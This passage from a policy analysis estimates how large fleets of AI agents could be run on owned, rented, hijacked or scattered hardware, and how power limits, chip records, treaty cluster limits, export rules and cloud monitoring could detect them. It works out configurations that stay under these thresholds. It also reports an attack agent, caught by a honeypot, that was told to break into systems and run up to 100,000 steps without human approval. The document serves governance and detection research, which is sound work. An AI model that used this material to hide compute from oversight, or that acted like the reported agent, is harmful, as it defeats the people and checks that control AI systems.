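Estimates of the largest possible hidden site are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it has traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A single hidden site could hold at most that many, and only if it contained every missing chip. They consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, but say nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 if its operator works hard to conceal it.

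Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. They point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much electricity, so a government could power such a site without the public grid. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that underwater data centres would also be hard to find with inspections and satellite images.

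These are projects for governments. Even 10,000 H200s, an older and inefficient choice, could run 14,000 V4 Pro agents at 30 tokens a second. A private operator running a few hundred agents would need far less concealment.

### Chip purchases

Buying the chips may leave a clearer trace than running them. Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, and their sales records can show where most of the chips went. A fleet of 1,000 agents needs between 17 and 1,000 GPUs, which cost roughly $0.8 million to $45 million. A seller would remember a private individual who ordered 1,000 GPUs. A company with a plausible business could buy three servers without attracting attention, because universities and start-ups regularly order such machines.

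Records also become less complete as chips change hands. Scher, Abecassis and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes this estimate and rates how well different methods would find clusters of each size.

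| Method, used by a government at home | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat | no | no |
| Monitoring of electricity use | somewhat | no | no | no |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | somewhat | somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Undercover operations | no | no | very useful | very useful |

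These are the treaty drafters' judgements, not test results. They expect governments to register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement and those above 1,000 by the tenth day. Even with mandatory reporting and police powers, they expect registering clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to take up to two years.

### Cluster limits in proposed agreements

Existing laws on powerful AI don't require anyone to register a fleet. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules. All are based on the computing used to train a model, and none imposes a duty for running one.

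Some proposed agreements would cover the machines themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten collected limits from eight proposals, three of which set one by the speed of a cluster. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which gives these approximate sizes:

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | no limit by speed |
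| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) | 100 | 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) | 1,000 | 100,000 |

MIRI chose the limit of 16 H100s with training in mind. A training run on that many would need about two years to reach the amount of computing that the treaty prohibits. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit is equivalent to 48 to 160 home computers.

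In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explained that someone could train a large model on many small clusters, each below the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. To correct this, the treaty now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that an evader would now need five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much.

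This change also matters for agents. Under the original limit, an operator could have run Kimi K3 on 16 unregistered H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but 2,256 GB of memory. K3's weights take up 1,560 GB, so any cluster that holds all of them on its GPUs now exceeds the limit. Smaller models still leave room for sizeable fleets:

| Largest tested or estimated set-up below MIRI's limit | Model | Agents |
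|---|---|---|
| Nine H200s | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 290 |
| Eight H200s | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64 |
| Eight H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens/s | 11 |
| Four B300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no speed limit | perhaps 100 |

The last figure is an estimate from the memory left over after loading the weights. A full B300 server, which can hold 384 agents, has 2,304 GB of memory and would need registration. The four Mac Studios that ran a compressed K3 for a single agent might need it too. Together they have 2,048 GB, but their processors and GPUs share it, and it's unclear whether the treaty counts shared memory.

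Under MIRI's draft, a registered fleet could legally keep running existing models in a monitored facility. Inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training a new one. An operator with bad intentions would still want to keep inspectors out of the building.

### Fleet sizes at 100 kilowatts, 1 megawatt and 10 megawatts

Observers outside see the power of the whole site, so the next table uses the facility power from the earlier fleet estimates.

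| Model, GPU and speed per agent | Agents at 100 kW | Agents at 1 MW | Agents at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 30 tokens/s | 2,900–4,600 | 29,000–46,000 | 290,000–460,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 58 tokens/s | 1,100–1,700 | 11,000–17,000 | 110,000–170,000 |
| Kimi K3, Vera Rubin, 50 tokens/s | 810–1,000 | 8,100–10,000 | 81,000–100,000 |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 63 tokens/s | 150–240 | 1,500–2,400 | 15,000–24,000 |
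| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200, 30 tokens/s | 90–140 | 900–1,400 | 9,000–14,000 |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 56 tokens/s | 50–80 | 500–800 | 5,000–8,000 |

If satellites reliably detect data centres of 10 megawatts or more, a fleet in one place becomes detectable at somewhere between 5,000 and 460,000 agents. No 1,000-agent fleet in the table comes near 10 megawatts. A 10,000-agent fleet reaches it when running K3 on GB300s at the lower benchmark result, and could reach it when running V4 Pro on H200s.

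Between 1 and 10 megawatts, the utility would know that it had a large customer, and in the EU the operator would have to report the site. A fleet reaches 1 megawatt at 500 agents with the least efficient combination and at 46,000 with the most efficient. Below 100 kilowatts, no clear physical sign sets a fleet on business premises apart. That much power can run at least 50 agents with any of these combinations and up to 4,600 with the most efficient.

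Much less extra power use would go unnoticed in a home. Under British Columbia's old cut-off, a household with average consumption could add about 2.6 kilowatts before appearing on the list. That is enough for one or two H200s running 32 to 64 agents on a small Qwen model.

### How the crossing points move

More efficient chips let the same electricity supply run more agents every year. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in AI chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If everything else stayed the same, a power limit would have to shrink at that rate to keep covering the same fleet:

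limit after n years = limit today ÷ 1.6ⁿ

A 10-megawatt limit would fall to 3.9 megawatts after two years and to just under 1 megawatt after five. By then, a fleet that satellites could find today would have about as much cooling equipment as a hotel.

Other things don't stay the same. Software raises capacity as well, while larger models and longer contexts reduce it. The yearly change in the number of agents per megawatt is roughly:

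chip improvement × software improvement ÷ growth in work per agent

Suppose software doubles capacity each year, a cautious assumption given that tuning quadrupled the number of Kimi K2.5 sessions on the same GPUs. An operator who keeps using the same model could then run 3.2 times as many agents per megawatt after one year and ten times as many after two. Over those two years, one megawatt of GB300-class equipment would go from about 2,000 K3 agents to 20,000.

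An operator who always moves to the largest open model might see little change in capacity. Switching from V4 Pro to K3 on GB300s cut capacity to one-seventh, but upgrading the hardware to Vera Rubin recovered most of the loss.

Which case applies depends on the task. Once a model writes convincing messages for fake accounts, the operator has little reason to pay for a larger one, so the fleet gets harder to notice every year. Breaking into well-defended networks may require the newest model, because defenders also improve, so a power limit could stay useful for longer against fleets used for that purpose.

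Limits based on chips have a similar problem. A limit on the number of chips loosens as chips get faster, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that they get about 1.6 times faster each year. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for arithmetic speed, but agents also depend on memory, bandwidth and the connections between chips. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one, yet the GB300 ran 41 times as many V4 Pro agents per chip in AA-AgentPerf. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an operator could run 22 agents on 16 H200s or about 345 on six GB300s. Part of that gap comes from poor software on the H200, and six GB300s would probably do somewhat worse per chip than a full rack.

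MIRI's memory limit reduces both numbers but not the gap. It would allow nine H200s running 13 agents, or four GB300s running up to 230.

In an emergency, the draft treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step. That limit on arithmetic speed would still allow eight H200s, enough for about 250 agents on a small Qwen model, unless the memory limit were lowered too. Halving the memory limit to 640 GB would allow only four H200s and 128 agents, but two well-equipped Mac Studios together have more memory than that. To cover the single H200 that can write for 10,000 personas, governments would have to register machines with less memory than some desktop computers.

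## Fleets on rented, hijacked or scattered hardware

The power thresholds in the previous section assume that an operator runs the whole fleet at one site and pays for its electricity. Operators can also rent GPUs, use other people's machines without permission, or spread a fleet over many small sites. Utilities and satellites may still detect the electricity use and cooling equipment, but these signs no longer lead to the operator.

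### What a GPU rental company knows

A fleet of 1,000 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on 47 rented GB300s would draw 59 to 94 kilowatts, inside a data centre that might draw a thousand times as much for its other customers. The building is already known, and one more customer doesn't change how it looks, so the evidence of the fleet is in the provider's records.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe the information large cloud companies have about their customers. The companies check customers' identities and keep billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers. They know which servers each customer reserved and for how long, and they measure energy use, traffic between servers, and traffic in and out of the data centre. Some also record how busy the GPUs are. They don't collect customers' code or data, because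 that would violate their privacy.

These records would show that someone had kept 47 GPUs busy for a month, but not why. Traffic volume wouldn't explain much either, because text takes up little space. If 1,000 agents each write 58 tokens a second for 41% of the time, together they produce about 100 kilobytes a second, less than one video stream. The web pages and files the agents fetch would add more traffic, but ordinary businesses fetch those too.

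Smaller providers may know less, since some reportedly do hardly any identity checks.

### The US rule on remote use of chips

US export law has begun to require some checks on who uses chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, used to refuse by default to license sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China. Since January 2026, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has decided case by case. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the buyer checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and must list any intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba.

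A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies getting around limits on chip shipments by using the same chips remotely in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Overseas data centres that serve companies in these countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

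Computing counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. By NVIDIA's ratings, an H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a GB300 about 60,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 200 GB300s. The 200 GB300s could run 600 Kimi K3 agents at 63 tokens a second, or about 4,300 V4 Pro agents at 58. Data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold just by dividing a service among its own buildings.

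The rule has little effect on most of the fleets in this comparison. It is meant to keep American chips away from Chinese companies, and a customer in Europe or the United States could rent any number of GPUs without triggering it. But the threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries combined. If so, a site with large Chinese customers would also have to identify small ones.

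*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a US rule that exempts recommendation systems in online shops and social media. To use the exemption, a provider needs to know what its customer is running, which cloud companies don't normally record. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, which will add to the records of where chips are.

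### Adding up workloads from several providers

A customer might divide its work among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. They designed a way to detect it in training runs.

Their method compares three figures for each workload against set limits: its total number of operations, its operations per second, and the traffic between its servers. A workload that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious workloads if they run one after another, or side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the total is too high, someone inspects the customer. Adding fake activity can disguise a training run but doesn't remove the arithmetic that training requires.

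Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that those companies know who their customers are, and that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months. They also assume that providers report large workloads to one another or to a regulator. Providers do this only partially today. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because several countries would have to cooperate.

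The method might flag a large fleet even though it wasn't designed for one. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on speed so low that nobody below it could train a leading model in less than three or four years. If such a model takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, the three-year limit is:

10^26 operations ÷ 3 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second

That is the speed of about 420 GB300s, or 320 with the four-year limit. A customer would reach it by running roughly 1,000 to 1,300 K3 agents at 63 tokens a second, or 7,000 to 9,000 V4 Pro agents at 58. Any company with a popular chatbot would reach it too. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but far more companies run models for their customers.

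The method works much less well if the fleet is split into several parts. The parts of a training run have to exchange updates about as large as the model. In experiments with small models, researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of 500, but Seferis and Fist argue that for a leading model even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be easy to detect. They identify one case in which their method fails, when the parts exchange almost nothing.

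This is normal for agents. Each copy of the model serves its own agents, which at most send each other messages and files. The 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident sent about 70,000 messages and files in six days. The other assumptions don't hold for fleets either. A great many companies can host a single server. A fleet is also useful from its first day, so a method that only slows the operator down gives less protection. The customer's identity could link the parts of a fleet if providers checked it reliably and shared it.

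### An agent that used strangers' models

Hijacked hardware leaves no rental record or electricity bill in the operator's name. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent built to work this way (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). It searches the internet for AI models that anyone can use without a password and uses them to plan its attacks, while their owners pay for the computing.

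Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers' software found it in the summer and sent it the agent's complete instructions, with descriptions of about 74 tools. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. A day later, a request from another address asked the decoy to decode a command that installs mining software.

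The decoy didn't carry out any of this, so the case is good evidence of the attackers' aims but not of their results. Markovic, reporting Symantec's findings, doesn't say how many servers were hijacked. The limit of 100,000 steps also looks ambitious. At one model call every 29 seconds, the pace of the coding traces in the first section, that many steps would take 34 days, and few exposed servers stay reachable that long.

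Attackers look for such servers. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. A similar decoy run by the security company GreyNoise recorded over 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Techzine reports that attacks begin within hours of a server appearing in public scan results.

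### Counts of exposed servers

The best counts are for Ollama, a popular free program for running models, which has no built-in password protection. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint count by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year.

| | SentinelLABS | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
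| Period | 293 days | 362 days, to February 2026 |
| Servers or addresses seen in total | 175,108 | 152,137 |
| Reachable on one day | no figure | 13,254 on average, 16,059 on the last day |
| Long-lived | about 23,000 | about 15,700 seen on at least 90 days |
| Most common models | 8 to 14 billion parameters | SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters |

The totals greatly overstate how many servers an attacker could use at once. On an average day, fewer than a tenth of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found were reachable. A quarter appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five. Some of this turnover may be due to machines changing address.

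The counts also miss servers that run other software. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) examined 13 programs for serving models and found text or chat generation open to the internet on 11 of them, though a fair share of the servers refused access. The counts may also include decoys like Symantec's among the "exposed" Ollama servers.

### Small models and perhaps 4,000 agents

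Most exposed servers run small, heavily compressed models. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model versions it saw were stored at 4 bits per parameter. Xu and colleagues reported that SmolLM2 was on about 6,400 servers a day in January 2026. That model is a 271-megabyte file and far too small to plan an attack. Visitors can often change which models are installed, so the hardware is a more important limit than the models already there.

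An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 5 GB. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Xu and colleagues saw most often, a context of 20,000 tokens adds about 2.6 GB at 16 bits per number. A decent gaming card can hold both. Larger models run very slowly without a graphics card. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested 27-billion-parameter models on ordinary processors, which generated 2.4 tokens a second on a 2022 desktop machine and 0.6 on a 2018 laptop-class one. A 200-token tool call would take about one and a half minutes on the first and five and a half on the second. Almost none of these machines can run Kimi K3 or V4 Pro, since even a compressed K3 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

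The most useful group in the SentinelLABS data is about 5,000 servers that are set up to use tools and are online 87% of the time, so about 4,350 are available at any moment. In imec's test, a small desktop could reliably serve only one agent, so one agent per server is a reasonable guess. A single attacker might therefore run around 4,000 agents on small models, but only by controlling all these servers, with no owners or rival attackers using them.

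About 136 rented H200s running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 32 agents on each, could host the same number of agents for around $480 an hour. Hijacking machines saves that rent and hides the customer, but it doesn't provide the large models that difficult work needs. Hijacking is much better suited to influence campaigns. About 42 machines as fast as the M5 Max laptop in the second section could write the messages for 10,000 online personas, not counting the time to read the input.

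The owners might not notice the extra electricity. A 350-watt graphics card that runs all day uses 8.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs 84 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If each of the 4,350 machines had such a card, the group would draw about 1.5 megawatts, spread across thousands of addresses.

Attackers can use stronger models by stealing the keys to someone's account with an AI company, or by finding a gateway that a business left open. Markovic reports that the Symantec agent's targets included such gateways. The AI company can see traffic from either route and cut it off.

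### What scattering costs in agents per GPU

An operator could also buy the hardware and spread it across many sites. Each site would normally need a whole copy of the model, because splitting one copy across sites would be far too slow. With 120 exchanges per token, as in the Mac Studio example, a 20-millisecond delay between two sites would add 2.4 seconds to each token.

Every extra copy takes up memory that could have held agents' caches. If memory is the only limit, the capacity is:

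agents per GPU = (memory per GPU − weights ÷ GPUs at the site) ÷ cache per agent

For V4 Pro, the weights and other fixed data take up about 768 GB. A server with eight B300s, at 288 GB each, held 384 agents, which leaves 4 GB per agent after the fixed data. For sites that each hold one copy of the model, the formula gives 69 agents per GPU with 72 GPUs, 48 with eight, and 24 with four.

Kimi K3 is larger, but the measured loss is smaller. Running 1,000 K3 agents at 50 tokens a second takes 490 GPUs in GB300 racks or 640 in single B300 servers, according to SemiAnalysis' August results. At one server per site, the 640 GPUs would occupy 80 sites, each drawing 10 to 16 kilowatts.

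A small model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fits on one H200, so it loses nothing until the operator turns to home machines.

| Model | Site | Agents per GPU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 50 tokens/s | GB300 rack | 2.1 | – |
| Kimi K3, 50 tokens/s | eight B300s | 1.6 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no speed limit | 72 GPUs (calculated) | 69 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no speed limit | eight B300s | 48 | 30% |
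| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no speed limit | four B300s (calculated) | 24 | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one H200 | 32 | none |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one DGX Spark | 1 | 97% |

The calculated 69 is an upper limit because the GPUs might be too slow for that many agents, so the true loss for V4 Pro may be smaller. The last row compares different chips. The Spark uses only about five to eight times as much power per agent.

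Sites with a single agent waste the most capacity, and the share they waste depends on the length of the input. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collected test results for Llama 3.1 70B on servers with eight H100s. A server generated about 17,500 tokens a second when handling many short requests at once, and about 1,600 with inputs of 20,000 tokens. The memory bandwidth of the eight GPUs would limit one agent to about 380 tokens a second, so a server with only one agent would leave at least 98% of its capacity unused with short requests and about three quarters unused with long inputs.

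An operator who can afford whole servers loses only about a quarter to a third of the fleet's capacity by scattering it, and removes nearly all the physical signs that come from size. However, 80 sites also need 80 leases, deliveries and electricity accounts, and people to repair the machines, any of which could give the fleet away.

### Evidence from records, networks and victims

| Hardware | Physical signs | Records | What others can see |
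|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own site | grow with the fleet | chip purchases, electricity account | attacks, posts and other outside activity |
| Rented | belong to a known data centre | identity, payment, hours of use | the same |
| Hijacked | spread among the victims | none in the operator's name | the same, plus searches for servers and the agents' full instructions |
| Scattered | small at each site | many purchases and leases | the same as for one site |

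There is a good case that records and behaviour can replace physical signs such as power use and heat. A power meter can't distinguish a fleet that attacks hospitals from one that answers customers' questions, but the hospitals can recognise an attack. Symantec's decoy captured the attackers' full instructions, which are much better evidence of intent than heat from a building. An operator who relies on strangers' servers risks exposing instructions to a decoy with every request. Searching for servers can also expose the operator. According to Techzine, investigators linked one campaign against exposed AI servers to someone with the alias "Hecker", partly through the campaign's own control panel.

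Ten cloud and hosting providers account for 47% of all daily observations of exposed servers in the data from Xu and colleagues. If those providers warned their customers or changed the default settings, many of the servers would no longer be exposed. Among customers who rent hardware for fleets, the largest run the most agents and are the easiest to find in the records.

However, this evidence often comes late, and someone needs a reason to look for it. A victim sees an attack but not the size of the fleet behind it. In the Hugging Face incident, outsiders first assumed that one or two agents had done the work of 700. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that in many incidents the monitoring data contains no sign that the attackers used AI. It could identify AI use in one case because the attackers had left their development tools on a device it could examine.

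There may be nobody responsible for cleaning up hijacked servers, either. SentinelLABS couldn't determine what kind of network 16 to 19% of the servers were on. Many others were on home connections, where no hosting company can switch them off and an attack looks like a household's ordinary traffic. Owners rarely fix security flaws. For each of five known flaws that Xu and colleagues tracked, fewer than 3% of the servers with an affected version later upgraded at the same address.

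Some fleets have no victims to report them. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem needed little from the outside world, and a fleet that searched downloaded software for flaws could attract just as little attention until someone used the flaws it found. If such a fleet ran on rented GPUs, the provider would see a customer who paid on time and kept the machines busy. If the operator ran V4 Pro on three B300 servers they owned, the fleet could have more than 1,000 agents, and the main record of it would be the order for the servers.
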